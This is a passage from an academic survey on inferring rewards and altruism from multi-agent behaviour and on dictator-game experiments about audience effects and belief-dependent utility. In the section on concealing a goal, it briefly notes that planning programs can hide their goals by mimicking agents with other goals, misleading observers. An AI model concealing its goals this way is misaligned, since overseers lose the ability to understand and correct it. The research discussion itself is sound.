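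Extra structure in the game can make rewards identifiable. Freihaut and Ramponi show that rewards are identifiable up to a constant in a zero-sum game where each reward is a sum of separate terms, one for each player's action. Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, also assume a zero-sum game and build the payoffs from $d$ known features. The observer can then identify the payoffs if and only if the players' behaviour supplies $d$ independent equations. Players with $m$ and $n$ actions supply at most $m+n-2$, so two players with three actions each give at most four equations for a table of nine payoffs. When there are fewer than $d$ equations, Liao and colleagues estimate the set of payoffs that fit the behaviour. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (2026) also estimates a set of payoffs instead of picking one.

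A zero-sum model cannot measure altruism, though, because it fixes in advance how each player's reward relates to the other's. Villin and Dimitrakakis keep the additive form and let the weight vary.

Both they and Freihaut and Ramponi cite Leonardos and colleagues (2021) for the claim that a given set of rewards has only one QRE. This is true of the noisy hunters above but not of more careful ones. If both hunters have $\beta = 5$, they almost always hunt stag in one equilibrium and hunt hare 99 per cent of the time in another. Identifying rewards from observed play doesn't require a unique equilibrium, only that the observed policies satisfy the equilibrium equation. But if there is more than one equilibrium, an observer who knew everyone's rewards might still be unable to predict what a new group would do.

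### Why a second group helps

Villin and Dimitrakakis first prove that observing one group is not enough to identify its members' intrinsic rewards, even if the observer already knows everyone's altruism level. As with a single agent, the rewards can be recovered only up to potential shaping. In a group, however, the transition function an agent faces depends on its partners, so changing the partners changes which false rewards fit its behavior.

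For example, suppose a cook can pass a tomato to her partner by leaving it on the counter. One partner turns it into soup by the next step 90 per cent of the time, and another does so 10 per cent of the time. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an observer who had seen only the cook with the first partner could add 4.05 to her reward for passing the tomato and subtract 5 from her reward for whatever she does once soup is ready. These changes cancel because the expected discounted loss is $0.9 \times 0.9 \times 5 = 4.05$. With the second partner, the expected loss is only 0.45, so the false reward overvalues passing the tomato by 3.6 and predicts that she will pass far more tomatoes than she does.

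The theorem requires the two groups to differ enough, which Villin and Dimitrakakis express as a condition on the rank of a matrix. The matrix places the transition functions the agent faces in the two groups side by side. The condition holds if constants are the only potentials that change the agent's reward in the same way in both groups. It fails if the two sets of partners behave alike or if their actions don't affect what happens next.

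Observing a selfish agent in two such groups determines its intrinsic reward up to a constant. If the agent isn't selfish, the estimate of its reward may still be off by an amount that varies from state to state, because an error in the estimates of its partners' rewards could hide the mistake. The observer therefore has to see the partners in two groups as well.

The main theorem covers the case where altruism is also unknown. If the observer sees each of $n+1$ agents in two groups that satisfy the rank condition, the observer can identify the agents' altruism levels exactly and their intrinsic rewards up to a constant. One more person than the group size can be enough. For example, three cooks who work in pairs form three pairs, and each cook appears in two.

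To see why, suppose the observer wrongly doubles Ada's altruism level and tries to keep her predicted behaviour the same. Changing her estimate of the future won't work, because the rank condition lets that estimate shift only by a constant, whereas her concern for others varies with the state. Changing her own reward won't work either, because each partner would need a different correction. The last option is to halve everyone else's rewards, but then those rewards no longer fit their own behaviour.

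The theorem as stated has exceptions. If other people's intrinsic rewards never vary, Ada's concern for them makes no difference to what she does, so nobody could measure it. If everyone has an altruism level of −1, the observer can add the same bonus to everyone's intrinsic reward in any state without changing any behaviour. Suppose each cook gains 1 whenever the kitchen is warm. Each also loses 1 because her partner gains, so the bonus cancels out however the cooks are paired. Exact cases like these are unlikely, but the observer will need a great deal of data for groups that come close to them.

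An observer who takes part can choose what the other agent responds to. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, study games in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds with Boltzmann noise. They prove that watching one fixed pair of policies can leave the leader unable to find a good policy, even with unlimited data. In the stag hunt, suppose the leader hunts stag half the time and the follower's log-odds of choosing stag are +1. This fits a follower for whom stag is better by 3 when the leader hunts stag and hare is better by 1 otherwise. It also fits a follower for whom those figures are 5 and 3. If the leader always hunts stag, the log-odds become +3 for the first follower and +5 for the second.

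Bergerault and colleagues' algorithm chooses the leader's policies that reveal the most about the follower's reward. The leader's loss from relying on the learned reward shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so halving it takes four times as much data. They prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate, apart from logarithmic factors. In a simulated wildlife park where rangers learn what poachers want, the algorithm roughly matched or beat every other method tested, including those that had the advantage of watching an expert patrol. The results cover only single-move games, played repeatedly, in which the follower's reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the model doesn't include altruism.

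### Two ways to estimate both parts

The rank condition is hard to check in practice, so Villin and Dimitrakakis recommend collecting data from whatever groups are available and using Bayesian inference. They offer two methods.

The direct method proposes intrinsic rewards and altruism levels for everyone, computes the equilibrium in each group, and checks how probable the recorded actions are under that equilibrium. Computing the equilibria takes a long time.

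The policy-first method begins by inferring which policies each group probably followed, without considering rewards. It then judges possible rewards by how nearly optimal those policies would be under them:

$$P(R \mid \pi, \beta) \propto P(R)\,e^{-c\,\Delta_{R,\beta}(\pi)}$$

The gap $\Delta$ is zero at an equilibrium and grows as the agents' policies depart from it, and $c$ sets how strictly the method penalises departures. One version of the gap measures how much an agent could gain by changing its policy. The other measures how far each agent's policy is from a Boltzmann response to its partners, which is much quicker to compute. In Villin and Dimitrakakis's 2025 preprint, the policy-first method with this second gap took about six minutes on the main test, while the direct method took an hour and three quarters.

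The faster version of the policy-first method has a gap of zero only for Boltzmann policies. It tolerates departures from that model but treats them as errors, so Villin and Dimitrakakis's claim that the method needs no assumption about how people choose is only partly true of this version. They acknowledge that both gaps may fail to capture human irrationality.

The main test used randomly generated games with 512 states and groups of three drawn from four simulated agents. Altruism levels ranged from −5 to 5. Every method received the same number of recordings, but the two competing methods, MAMQL and MAAIRL, could use recordings from only one group. Villin and Dimitrakakis scale the squared errors so that random guessing scores 1.

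| Method | Altruism error, several groups | Altruism error, one group |
|---|---|---|
| Policy-first, Boltzmann gap | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| Policy-first, gain from changing policy | 0.392 | 1.431 |
| Direct | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| MAMQL | – | 0.855 |
| MAAIRL | – | 3.313 |

If a random guess is a uniform draw from −5 to 5, then always answering 0 would score 0.5. Under the same assumption, the best method typically missed an agent's altruism level by about 0.6 with several groups and by about 2.4 with one group. An error of 0.6 is small enough to tell a helper from a rival in most cases, but an error of 2.4 often isn't.

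The direct method did well with one group, at 0.059, which Villin and Dimitrakakis call surprising. The result is consistent with the theorem, which concerns only what the data alone determine. The methods also assume that every intrinsic reward lies between 0 and 1, which excludes many false rewards, including the 4.05 for passing a tomato. The direct method also uses the same model of choice that generated the data.

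It was less reliable in a second set of games with four players, where its estimates got worse with more recordings. Villin and Dimitrakakis think this is because the equilibria became harder to fit. In those games, the policy-first method did poorly with one group and much better with five. Using still more groups involved a trade-off, because it left fewer recordings for each group.

Both methods in the preprint also had trouble when the agents were very noisy or nearly deterministic. When the prior contained almost no information about the rewards, estimates of intrinsic reward were no better than guesses, even with several groups to learn from. Altruism estimates depended more on the methods' settings than reward estimates did, so anyone measuring altruism in real people would need to choose those settings with particular care.

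### Kind agents in a kitchen

Villin and Dimitrakakis then tested whether the inferred rewards were good enough to act on. Three simulated chefs worked in pairs in a small kitchen based on the video game *Overcooked*. One wanted to deliver soup, one wanted to cook it and one wanted both. They could help each other by passing ingredients or get in each other's way by blocking the pot. All were selfish or slightly antisocial, with altruism levels between −0.25 and 0.

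An artificial partner then replaced one chef. It pursued that chef's inferred reward plus $\lambda_{AI}$ times the other chef's inferred reward, and the experimenters could set $\lambda_{AI}$ from −8 to 8. The other chef was now purely selfish. The last column shows how much her results differed from her results with a partner that knew the true rewards, averaged over all settings of $\lambda_{AI}$.

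| Method | Pairs observed | Error in intrinsic rewards | Error in the other chef's results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy-first, Boltzmann gap | Three | 0.016 | 0.025 |
| Policy-first, Boltzmann gap | One | 0.225 | 0.330 |
| MAMQL | One | 0.330 | 0.450 |

With three pairs, the policy-first method produced partners that were almost as helpful or as obstructive as intended, although its data included no helpful chefs. With MAMQL, raising $\lambda_{AI}$ did not improve the other chef's results and sometimes made them worse. The partner multiplies its estimate of what the other chef wants by $\lambda_{AI}$, so if that estimate is wrong, raising $\lambda_{AI}$ gives the error more weight.

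Most of the difference between the two methods comes from the number of pairs. When the policy-first method learned from only one pair, its error rose from 0.025 to 0.330, much closer to MAMQL's 0.450. Its partners also imitated the intended behaviour less accurately than MAMQL's did. Villin and Dimitrakakis did not adapt MAMQL to learn from several pairs, so the comparison can't show how well it would have done if they had.

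The experiment is a weaker test of how well altruism itself can be measured. The policy-first method's altruism error with three pairs was 0.008, but the chefs' true levels all lay within a quarter of a point of each other. If the error is on the same scale as in the random games, the typical estimate was off by about 0.37, and always answering 0 would have been more accurate. Errors in estimating altruism did no harm in the kitchen, because the artificial partner needed to know only what the chefs wanted for themselves.

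### Caring more about some people than others

The demonstrators in these experiments were all simulated agents that followed the equilibrium model, and each had the same level of altruism toward every partner. Villin and Dimitrakakis say they assumed a fixed level for simplicity and could relax this. But identification depends on altruism staying fixed while the partner changes, and people care more about friends than about strangers.

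Suppose Ada dislikes carrying boxes, with an own reward of −1. She has an altruism level of 1 towards Ben, who gains 2 from her help, and −1 towards Dan, who gains 1. Her log-odds of helping are +1 with Ben and −2 with Dan. An observer who assumes a single altruism level $\lambda$ has to solve

$$r + 2\lambda = 1 \qquad r + \lambda = -2$$

The solution is $\lambda = 3$ and $r = -5$, which fits both observations perfectly. Ada looks like a very generous person who hates carrying boxes. The mistake would show up with a stranger who gained 3 from her help. The observer would expect her to help 98 per cent of the time, but if she doesn't care about strangers, she will help only 27 per cent.

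If she has a separate altruism level for each person, every new partner adds another unknown. The observer would do better to vary how much the same partner benefits from help, for example by lending Ben a trolley on some days.

The model also assumes that everyone is equally noisy, so the estimate of Ada's altruism towards Ben depends partly on how noisy Ben's choices are. The observer estimates Ben's gain from those choices. If he chooses less noisily than the observer assumes, with $\beta = 2$ instead of 1, the observer estimates his gain as 4 instead of 2, and Ada's altruism towards him as a half instead of 1.

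### When people misjudge what others want

The agents in this model know each other's intrinsic rewards. Villin and Dimitrakakis consider this reasonable for people who are familiar with each other, and point out that agents without this knowledge would change their behaviour as they learned. But even close friends can misjudge what the other wants, as when they give unwanted presents.

Suppose Ada has an own reward of −1 and an altruism level of 1, and believes that Ben gains 2 from her help. She knows that Carl gains nothing. Her log-odds are +1 with Ben and −1 with Carl, as before, so the observer infers that her concern for Ben adds 2. To find her altruism level, the observer divides this by what Ben really gains:

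| What Ben really gains | Altruism level the observer infers |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 4 |
| −1 | −2 |

In the last row, Ben would rather pack the van himself. Ada is trying to be kind, but the observer concludes that she helps to annoy him.

She could also be wrong about Carl. If she hasn't noticed his trolley and thinks he gains 2 as well, she will help both men equally often, and the observer will conclude that she enjoys carrying boxes and cares about neither of them. Replacing Ben with someone who gains nothing therefore separates her motives only if she knows that the person gains nothing.

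An observer could allow for such mistakes by replacing Ben's reward in Ada's formula with her estimate of it, but then part of the proof no longer holds. The proof relied on Ben's own choices to show what he wanted, which ruled out doubling Ada's altruism and halving his reward. Ben's choices don't show what Ada thinks he wants, so the observer could double her altruism and halve her estimate, and the formula would still fit the observed choices.

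*MA-UITD* (2026) partly addresses this. It accepts that rewards in games that are neither purely competitive nor purely cooperative cannot be uniquely identified without extra assumptions. It then looks for rewards that make each agent's recorded actions more likely than the alternatives, given that agent's own predictions about the others. However, Ada can predict what Ben will do without knowing what he would like. She may correctly expect him to thank her and still not realise that he would rather she left the boxes alone.

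The observer therefore needs separate evidence of what Ada believes, such as what she has seen Ben choose, what he has told her, or what she says he would prefer. An experimenter could also tell her on randomly chosen days that he doesn't need help. If she believes this and stops helping, she was probably helping for his benefit. If she carries on, she may enjoy the work, or she may be helping because Ben knows she could help.

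## What do people do for an audience, and which goals are their own?

If Ada keeps helping Ben after learning that he doesn't need help, she may be thinking of how stopping would look. Economists study motives like this with the dictator game. An experimenter gives one participant, the dictator, money to divide with an anonymous receiver, who has to accept the split. They play once, so the dictator gains nothing by being generous. Dictators still give away 20 to 30 per cent of the money on average. An observer who recorded only the payments would conclude that dictators care how much the receiver gets.

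To check this, experimenters keep the possible payments the same and change what people know about them.

### Paying to keep the receiver in the dark

Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, asked 40 students to divide $10 with a receiver. The students knew that the receiver would see the instructions and learn what they had chosen. After they had decided, but before the receiver heard anything, the experimenters let them take $9 and leave instead, in which case the receiver would get nothing and never learn that there had been a game.

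Dictators who care only about how much money each person gets should not accept the offer. A selfish dictator does better by keeping all $10, and one who cares about the receiver does better by keeping $9 and giving $1. Yet 11 of the 40 dictators accepted, and nine of those 11 had just decided to give some money away.

Dana and colleagues considered whether the dictators had instead wanted to escape responsibility or avoid having a choice, or had assumed that the experimenters wanted them to take the offer. A second experiment therefore added a private game, which the receiver never heard about, whatever the dictator did. Any gift arrived with a note calling it an additional payment for the day's work. The other explanations apply equally to the private game, but there the receiver has no expectations for the dictator to escape.

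| | Dictators | Average planned gift | Planned to give nothing | Took $9 and left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 40 | $2.40 | 33% | 28% |
| Second experiment, receiver would know | 21 | $2.67 | 24% | 43% |
| Second experiment, private | 24 | $1.79 | 46% | 4% |

In the two groups whose receivers would know, 17 of the 43 dictators who had planned to give something left instead. Dana and colleagues conclude that people often give because they want to meet others' expectations, not because they care about their welfare. The groups were small, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference between exit rates of 43 and 4 per cent. The difference in planned gifts could easily be due to chance, so the evidence comes mainly from the exits.

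Some dictators gave for reasons other than what the receiver would think of them. Of the 61 whose receivers would know, 26 gave something and stayed, and in the private game 13 of 24 gave money to someone who would never find out. Even the private givers may have had an audience, because the experimenters knew. *Are All Dictator Game Results Artifacts?* offers another reason for doubt, that people who come to a laboratory and find only one thing to do may feel some urge to do it.

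*Giving in Dictator Games* (Koch and Normann, 2006) compared a standard double-blind dictator game, where the experimenters cannot tell who gave what, with a game in which recipients did not even know they were part of an experiment. *Social Image and the 50–50 Norm* (Andreoni and Bernheim, 2009) cites the later published version as evidence that what recipients might infer has little effect when recipients are sufficiently remote from the dictator. A double-blind game already removes part of the audience, which may be why removing more of it made little difference.

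Samuel Gaertner found a similar pattern outside the laboratory in 1973. A Black caller told white liberals and conservatives that he had used his last coin to dial their number by mistake, and asked them to call a tow truck. Liberals who heard the request were more likely than conservatives to help, but liberals were also more likely to hang up before he could ask.

### Choosing not to know

The dictators who took the $9 controlled what the receiver knew, but those in an experiment published by Dana, Weber and Kuang in 2007 could control what they themselves knew. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013) describes the experiment. Dictators chose between option A, which gave them $6 and the receiver $1, and option B, which gave each of them $5. When they knew these figures, 74 per cent chose B.

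In another version, dictators knew their own payments but not the receiver's. There was an even chance that the receiver's payments were swapped, which made A better for both players. Dictators could find out for free by clicking a button.

Anyone who would choose B to raise the receiver's payment from $1 to $5 has a reason to click, since the answer could change their choice. But 44 per cent didn't click. When A was in fact bad for the receiver, three quarters of those who had clicked chose B, but everyone who hadn't clicked chose A, so only 37 per cent chose B overall.

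Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, suspected the button itself might explain the result. Clicking takes a little effort and delays payment, and people tend to judge a harmful omission less severely than an equally harmful act. They ran a double-blind experiment that replaced the button with two folders, one that revealed the receiver's payments and one that didn't, so that looking and not looking took the same effort. The share choosing B fell from 78 per cent with full information to 22 per cent when dictators could avoid learning the receiver's payments.

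Fitting the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$ to the original figures gives a preference for B of +1.05 when dictators know the receiver's payments, and −0.53 when they have to look them up. The observer would infer a preference for fairness in the first group and a slight preference against it in the second, although the experimenters had assigned people from the same population to both.

The audience in these experiments could be the receiver or the dictator herself. Larson and Capra found that three in five of the dictators who looked and saw a conflict still chose A. They suggest that these dictators felt less guilty because the receiver couldn't tell whether they had looked. Or the dictators may have been protecting their opinion of themselves, in which case the choice depends partly on the dictator's belief about her own character.

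Spiekermann and Weiss suggest that some people may think the norm requires them to be fair only when they know the consequences. A dictator who thinks this has a narrower idea of fairness than the experimenters do, but she isn't pretending to care about it, so this account doesn't involve appearances. Fahrenwaldt, tho Pesch and colleagues (2024), in *What's moral wiggle room?*, point out that nobody had specified the desire to appear prosocial as a theory, and that researchers studying the effect differ considerably in how they understand its core concepts.

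### Hiding behind chance

Andreoni and Bernheim wanted to explain why many dictators give exactly half but few give slightly less. A concern for fairness alone doesn't explain this. Suppose giving $g$ dollars out of $10 bothers a dictator as much as losing $t(5-g)^2$ dollars would. Her best gift is then $5 - 1/(2t)$ dollars, which is $4.50 if $t = 1$ and $4.90 if $t = 5$. She gives less than half however large $t$ is, because near an equal split a little more unfairness hardly bothers her, while she values the extra money as much as before.

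They added a desire to look fair. If $x$ is the share she gives away, her utility is

$$U = F(1-x,\, m) + t\,G\!\left(x - \tfrac12\right)$$

Here $m$ is her social image, the audience's opinion of how much she cares about fairness, and $t$ is how much she actually cares. $F$ rises with both money and image, and $G$ is highest at an equal split. Giving 49 per cent would now mark her as someone who cares less than the people who give half, so she would damage her image to keep only a little more money.

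To test this, Andreoni and Bernheim gave dictators an excuse. With a known probability, a split imposed by chance replaced the dictator's choice, and the receiver couldn't tell whether this had happened. In a version Collins describes in *Reputation*, the dictators had $20 and were not anonymous. A computer picked either everything for the dictator or everything for the receiver, and only the dictator saw which.

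Suppose chance leaves the receiver with nothing half the time, and 30 per cent of the dictators who are free to choose also give nothing. A receiver who gets nothing should then put the probability that the dictator chose this at

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.3}{0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5} \approx 23\%$$

Without the forced splits, she would be certain that a dictator who gave nothing had chosen to. With them, her estimate of that probability would rise to about 38 per cent if 60 per cent of free dictators gave nothing, so the excuse gets weaker as more people use it.

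The theory predicts that some dictators will switch from giving half to giving exactly the amount that chance might have imposed. More of them should switch when a forced split is more likely, and changing the forced amount should change how much they give. Andreoni and Bernheim report that their participants followed these predictions closely. Varying both the probability and the amount tested the theory more thoroughly than a single comparison between observed and hidden choices could.

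### Concealing a goal

A dictator can also choose a gift that creates a false impression. Axel Ockenfels and Peter Werner ran a dictator game through the website of the German newspaper *Die Welt*, and Spiekermann reports the results. The 701 participants said what they would give if they had €1,000 and if they had €3,000. A dictator with €3,000 could look fair by giving €500, half of the smaller sum, if the receiver didn't know how much there had been. Exactly €500 out of €3,000 was the choice of 7.6 per cent of participants when the receiver wouldn't know the sum, compared with 2.6 per cent when the receiver would.

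People and planning programs can hide their goals by acting as an agent with a different goal would. An observer who takes the behaviour at face value will infer the wrong goal, and will become more confident in it as the deception continues. Ockenfels and Werner could detect the concealment because they compared cases where the receiver would learn the relevant fact with cases where the receiver would not. They could not have detected it from the size of the gifts alone.

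### Do pictures of eyes work as an audience?

Some psychologists have claimed that a picture of eyes can affect people's behaviour the way a real audience does. In *Nobody's Watching?* (2005), Haley and Fessler reported that people gave more in an anonymous dictator game when the computer screen displayed stylised eyes. In *Cues of Being Watched Enhance Cooperation in a Real-World Setting* (2006), Bateson, Nettle and Roberts reported that people in a university coffee room paid nearly three times as much into an honesty box when the notice above it had a picture of eyes instead of flowers.

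Later experiments often failed to find the effect. *Artificial Surveillance Cues Do Not Increase Generosity* (Northover, Pedersen and colleagues, 2017) combined the existing studies in two meta-analyses and found that pictures of eyes increased neither the amount people gave nor the chance that they gave anything. *Do 'Watching Eyes' Influence Antisocial Behavior?* (Dear, Dutton and Fox, 2019) estimates that such pictures reduce behaviour such as littering and theft by about a third. Pictures of eyes may therefore discourage bad behaviour, but the evidence that they encourage generosity is now weak.

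This dispute doesn't undermine the quiet-exit experiments, because the quiet exit changes what the receiver will know, whereas a picture changes only the physical scene.

### Utility that depends on beliefs

Ordinary game theory assigns each player a utility for each outcome. *Psychological Games and Sequential Rationality* (Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti, 1989) lets utility also depend on a player's own beliefs before the game begins, including beliefs about what others believe. In equilibrium, players do what is best for them given their beliefs, and those beliefs are correct. *Dynamic Psychological Games* (Battigalli and Dufwenberg, 2009) extends the theory to beliefs that change during play and to utilities that depend on other players' beliefs.

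Dana and colleagues adapt an example of Battigalli and Dufwenberg's, about a passenger who wants to tip a taxi driver whatever the driver expects. A dictator with $X$ dollars who gives $g$ has utility

$$U = X - g - \alpha\,|\mu - g|$$

where $\mu$ is the gift she thinks the receiver expects and $\alpha$ is how much she minds departing from it. Suppose $X = 10$ and $\mu = 5$. If she leaves quietly with $9, the receiver expects nothing and gets nothing, so her utility is 9.

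| $\alpha$ | Keep $10 | Give $5 | Leave with $9 | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5 | 5 | 9 | Plans to give nothing, and stays |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 5 | 9 | Plans to give nothing, but leaves |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 9 | Plans to give half, but leaves |

The model explains why both generous and selfish dictators took the $9, and why hardly anyone did so in the private game, where the receiver expects nothing and all three of these dictators would keep $10.

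However, it doesn't explain the dictators who gave half and stayed. They must have had some other motive, such as concern for the receiver. Suppose a dictator values each dollar the receiver gets at 0.85 of a dollar, and her $\alpha$ is 0.3. Giving $5 is worth 9.25 to her, compared with 8.5 for keeping everything and 9 for leaving, so she gives half and stays. But in the private game she would keep all $10. Refusing the quiet exit therefore doesn't prove that someone would have given the same amount without an audience.

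An observer can't infer both $\alpha$ and what a dictator thinks the receiver expects from the price she will pay to exit. In the simple model, a dictator with $\alpha$ below 1 will pay up to $\alpha\mu$ to leave. She would pay up to $2 if her $\alpha$ is 0.5 and she thinks the receiver expects $4, but also if her $\alpha$ is 0.4 and she thinks the receiver expects $5. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter has to find out or change what she thinks the receiver expects. People differ in this belief, and some of Dana and colleagues' participants said afterwards that they thought others expected them to keep everything.

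Klinowski let dictators choose the probability of a quiet exit, instead of only whether to take one. They first split $10 with another person, then secretly chose the probability that they would instead get $9 and the other person nothing. A higher probability indicates that someone gave more reluctantly.

Expectations can also be self-fulfilling. If $\alpha$ is 1.5, dictators give half when everyone expects half and nothing when everyone expects nothing, so either expectation turns out to be correct. An observer comparing two towns with different customs might conclude that people in one were generous and people in the other selfish, even though the residents of both had identical utility functions.

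### Why a reward for payments cannot represent this

An observer cannot explain the quiet exits with a reward function $r(\text{own money}, \text{receiver's money})$. The possible payments were the same in the private game as in the version where the receiver would know, so any such function predicts the same exit rate in both. With $\beta = 1$, the log-odds of leaving were −0.29 when the receiver would know and −3.14 in the private game, and no single value can match both.

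The reward function has to include the dictator's estimate of the receiver's beliefs because the dictator, like the woman in the office kitchen, responds to what she thinks the other person knows. The observer could fit the data from the ordinary game using only physical detail, with a reward function that penalised handing over the instruction sheet that explained to the receiver what the dictator had done. But that function would fail if the receiver couldn't read the sheet, or if she learned about the game from somebody in the corridor.

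### Is approval a goal, a means or a pressure?

Such a reward function lets an observer predict what a dictator will do with and without an audience, but it is less clear what the dictator wants.

Armstrong describes the ambiguity in a post on LessWrong. An agent presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, then presses a second button instead. Flipping the switch again reverses the change. The agent may want to press the first button, in which case the switch overrides its wishes like coercive brain surgery. It may want to press the second, in which case the switch frees it from "annoying social obligations". Or the switch may change what the agent enjoys. The agent behaves the same way in all three cases. Armstrong and Mindermann later proved that a preference for simple explanations doesn't resolve such ambiguities.

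Suppose we replace the switch with an audience, and the agent is now a player in the dictator game who gives half the money when the receiver will know and nothing otherwise. She may want to be fair but give in to temptation when nobody is looking, or she may want to keep the money but hold back when others will know.

Unlike Armstrong's agent, Dana and colleagues' dictators could operate the switch themselves, and a third of those whose receivers would otherwise have known paid a dollar to do so. Dana and colleagues compare them to someone who crosses the street to avoid a beggar. This is the best evidence for treating the audience as a pressure, but it isn't conclusive. In the model above, a dictator leaves because she wants, among other things, to meet expectations, and giving $5 is an expensive way to do it. An observer could call the term with $\alpha$ a goal or a pressure, and the model's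 predictions would be the same.

People also seek out audiences to help them do what they want. A student who wants to finish an essay may go to the library because she would be embarrassed to play games there. If the observer treated her behaviour in private as the best guide to her goals, it would conclude that she wanted to play games.

Andreoni and Bernheim consider social image a goal in its own right. They say observation and introspection suggest that people care deeply about what others think of them, and they object that experimenters often treat audiences as a nuisance that obscures "real" motives. The anonymous dictator game supports their view, since people give up money for the good opinion of a stranger who can do nothing for them.

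Approval could also be a means to something else. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), de Font-Reaulx argues that observers can infer some of a person's values from her other values, even when her actions have never revealed them. He is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin wouldn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, because a scorpion threatens health and safety, which nearly everyone values. He writes the value of an outcome $o$ as

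$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \text{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

where $r(o)$ is its intrinsic value and $\text{Impact}(o,x_i)$ is the difference the person expects it to make to another outcome $x_i$, weighted by how much she values that outcome. For example, suppose Miriam thinks a vaccination will reduce her risk of flu from 20 per cent to 5 per cent, and avoiding flu is worth 100 to her. The vaccination is then worth 15, even if she gets no enjoyment from it. An observer using ordinary IRL might conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding.

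The same calculation applies to approval. Approval is valuable to someone if it helps her make friends or keep her job, so an observer who knows she values those things can predict that she will want it. The observer can also predict that she will stop caring about approval when she thinks it won't help.

The anonymous dictators still cared about approval when it couldn't help them. Dana and colleagues suggest that a concern for appearances is so often useful that it has become automatic, and people can't turn it off when it serves no purpose. They cite Jon Elster's observation that most people wouldn't pick their noses in view of strangers on a passing train. If Dana and colleagues are right, the concern began as a means but no longer depends on its results. On de Font-Reaulx's formula, anything a person still values after she knows it leads to nothing else belongs in $r(o)$. But if she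 acts from habit, she may not value it at all.

Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, question whether preferences are the right thing to look for. AI alignment researchers often treat preferences as fixed and independent of other people. Tan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from values and reasons that are partly social. In their account, a person first judges the options by separate standards, such as whether a gift is fair and whether she can afford it, then weighs the standards against each other as far as she can, and then acts. An audience might change which standards she applies or how much weight each gets. On this view, there may be no single preference that the observer could uncover by removing the audience.

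One proposal is that an AI system should follow a person's informed and considered preferences where possible, and allow for the person's preferences to depend on society where appropriate. A general assistant should meet standards for a good assistant that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on.

Reflection can be biased, though. Spiekermann describes an experiment by James Konow in which pairs of people did equal work but received arbitrarily different credit. The dictators, who decided how to split the money, kept 59 per cent on average when they had the higher credit. They then divided money between two strangers in the same position, with nothing at stake for themselves, and still gave more to the one with the higher credit. People who hadn't first divided money for themselves split it equally. Some of the dictators seem to have convinced themselves that their earlier choice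 was fair. Negotiating standards in public has the opposite problem, because people are then also acting for an audience.

### Honesty and other people's feelings

Some researchers estimate how much weight people give to their image instead of deciding whether to count it. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Inside you are many wolves*, used a model of polite speech by Yoon and colleagues. A speaker has tasted someone's cake and has to say what she thought of it. Her utility for an utterance $u$, when her true opinion is $s$, is

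$$U(u) = \omega_{\text{inf}}\,U_{\text{inf}}(u;s) + \omega_{\text{soc}}\,U_{\text{soc}}(u) + \omega_{\text{pre}}\,U_{\text{pre}}(u)$$

The informational term is the logarithm of the probability the listener assigns to the speaker's true opinion after hearing $u$. The social term is the rating the listener will expect, since higher ratings are nicer to hear. The presentational term measures how well the utterance makes the speaker seem honest, kind or a mixture of the two, whichever she wants. All three terms depend on what the listener will believe, so this is another case of belief-dependent utility.

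Suppose the cake deserves one star out of five. This example leaves out the presentational term for now. In the last column, honesty and kindness each have a weight of one half.

| Utterance | Listener's probability for one star | Rating the listener expects | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Terrible" | 80% | 1.2 | 0.49 |
| "Not amazing" | 40% | 2.2 | 0.64 |
| "Amazing" | 1% | 4.8 | 0.10 |

She says it was not amazing. She would say it was terrible if honesty had nine tenths of the weight, and amazing if kindness did.

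Yoon and colleagues found that people use such indirect phrases when they try to be both informative and kind about something bad. Murthy and colleagues report that the presentational weight that best fit the human data was 0.62 for people asked to be informative, 0.44 for people asked to be kind and 0.54 for people asked to be both. So even people asked to be informative seem to have cared a good deal about how they came across.

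The weights are only as reliable as the model, and Murthy and colleagues acknowledge that a model this complex may not yield robust estimates. The weights also changed with the instructions, so they describe how someone speaks when an experimenter has given her a goal, not how much she cares about honesty in general.

Murthy and colleagues then fitted the model to answers from language models from 2024 and early 2025. On a scale from 0 (purely kind) to 1 (purely informative), versions that reasoned before answering projected an impression about 0.2 closer to informative than versions that didn't. Anthropic's and OpenAI's reasoning models also put more weight on giving information, but Google's didn't. In two smaller open models, the weights changed most during the first quarter of training on feedback. Murthy and colleagues gave the language models the speaker's true opinion as one to five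 stars, but the original study with people used zero to three hearts. The social weights depend on the size of the scale, so they are hard to compare directly between the two studies.

### What could an experiment settle?

Experiments can answer many of the questions that divide these accounts:

| Question | What an experimenter could vary |
|---|---|
| Whose opinion matters to her? | Whether the receiver, the experimenter or only she herself can know what she did |
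| Does she want approval for what it brings? | Whether the audience can ever reward or punish her |
| Does she misjudge what people expect? | Whether she learns what receivers actually expect |
| Would she rather have an audience? | The price of avoiding one, and the price of getting one |

The answer to the third question is probably yes for many people. In a bargaining experiment by Bicchieri and Chavez that Spiekermann reports, people making an offer could toss a coin to choose between an equal split and one that favoured them. They guessed that 76 per cent of receivers would consider the coin toss fair, but only 51 per cent did.

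It also helps to study the same person in several situations. In *Wigglers and the Willing*, a preprint, each participant divides money between herself and another person, between two other people, and again in a setting where she can deny responsibility for the result. How she divides money between two other people shows what she considers fair when she has nothing to gain, and comparing her choices in the other two settings shows how much she uses the excuse.

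The results would still leave some disagreements unresolved. Suppose a dictator gives $5 only because she thinks the receiver expects it, and the receiver actually expects nothing. De Font-Reaulx raises the general question of whether an AI system should serve what someone wants or what she would want if her beliefs were true. An experiment can show that this dictator would keep the money if she knew the truth, but it can't show that an assistant should help her keep it.

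An experimenter could also ask her privately whether she would like to stop caring what receivers think. She might welcome the change, as someone with stage fright would, or think it would make her a worse person. Her answer is evidence about her values, but whether it should outweigh her everyday behavior is a normative question.

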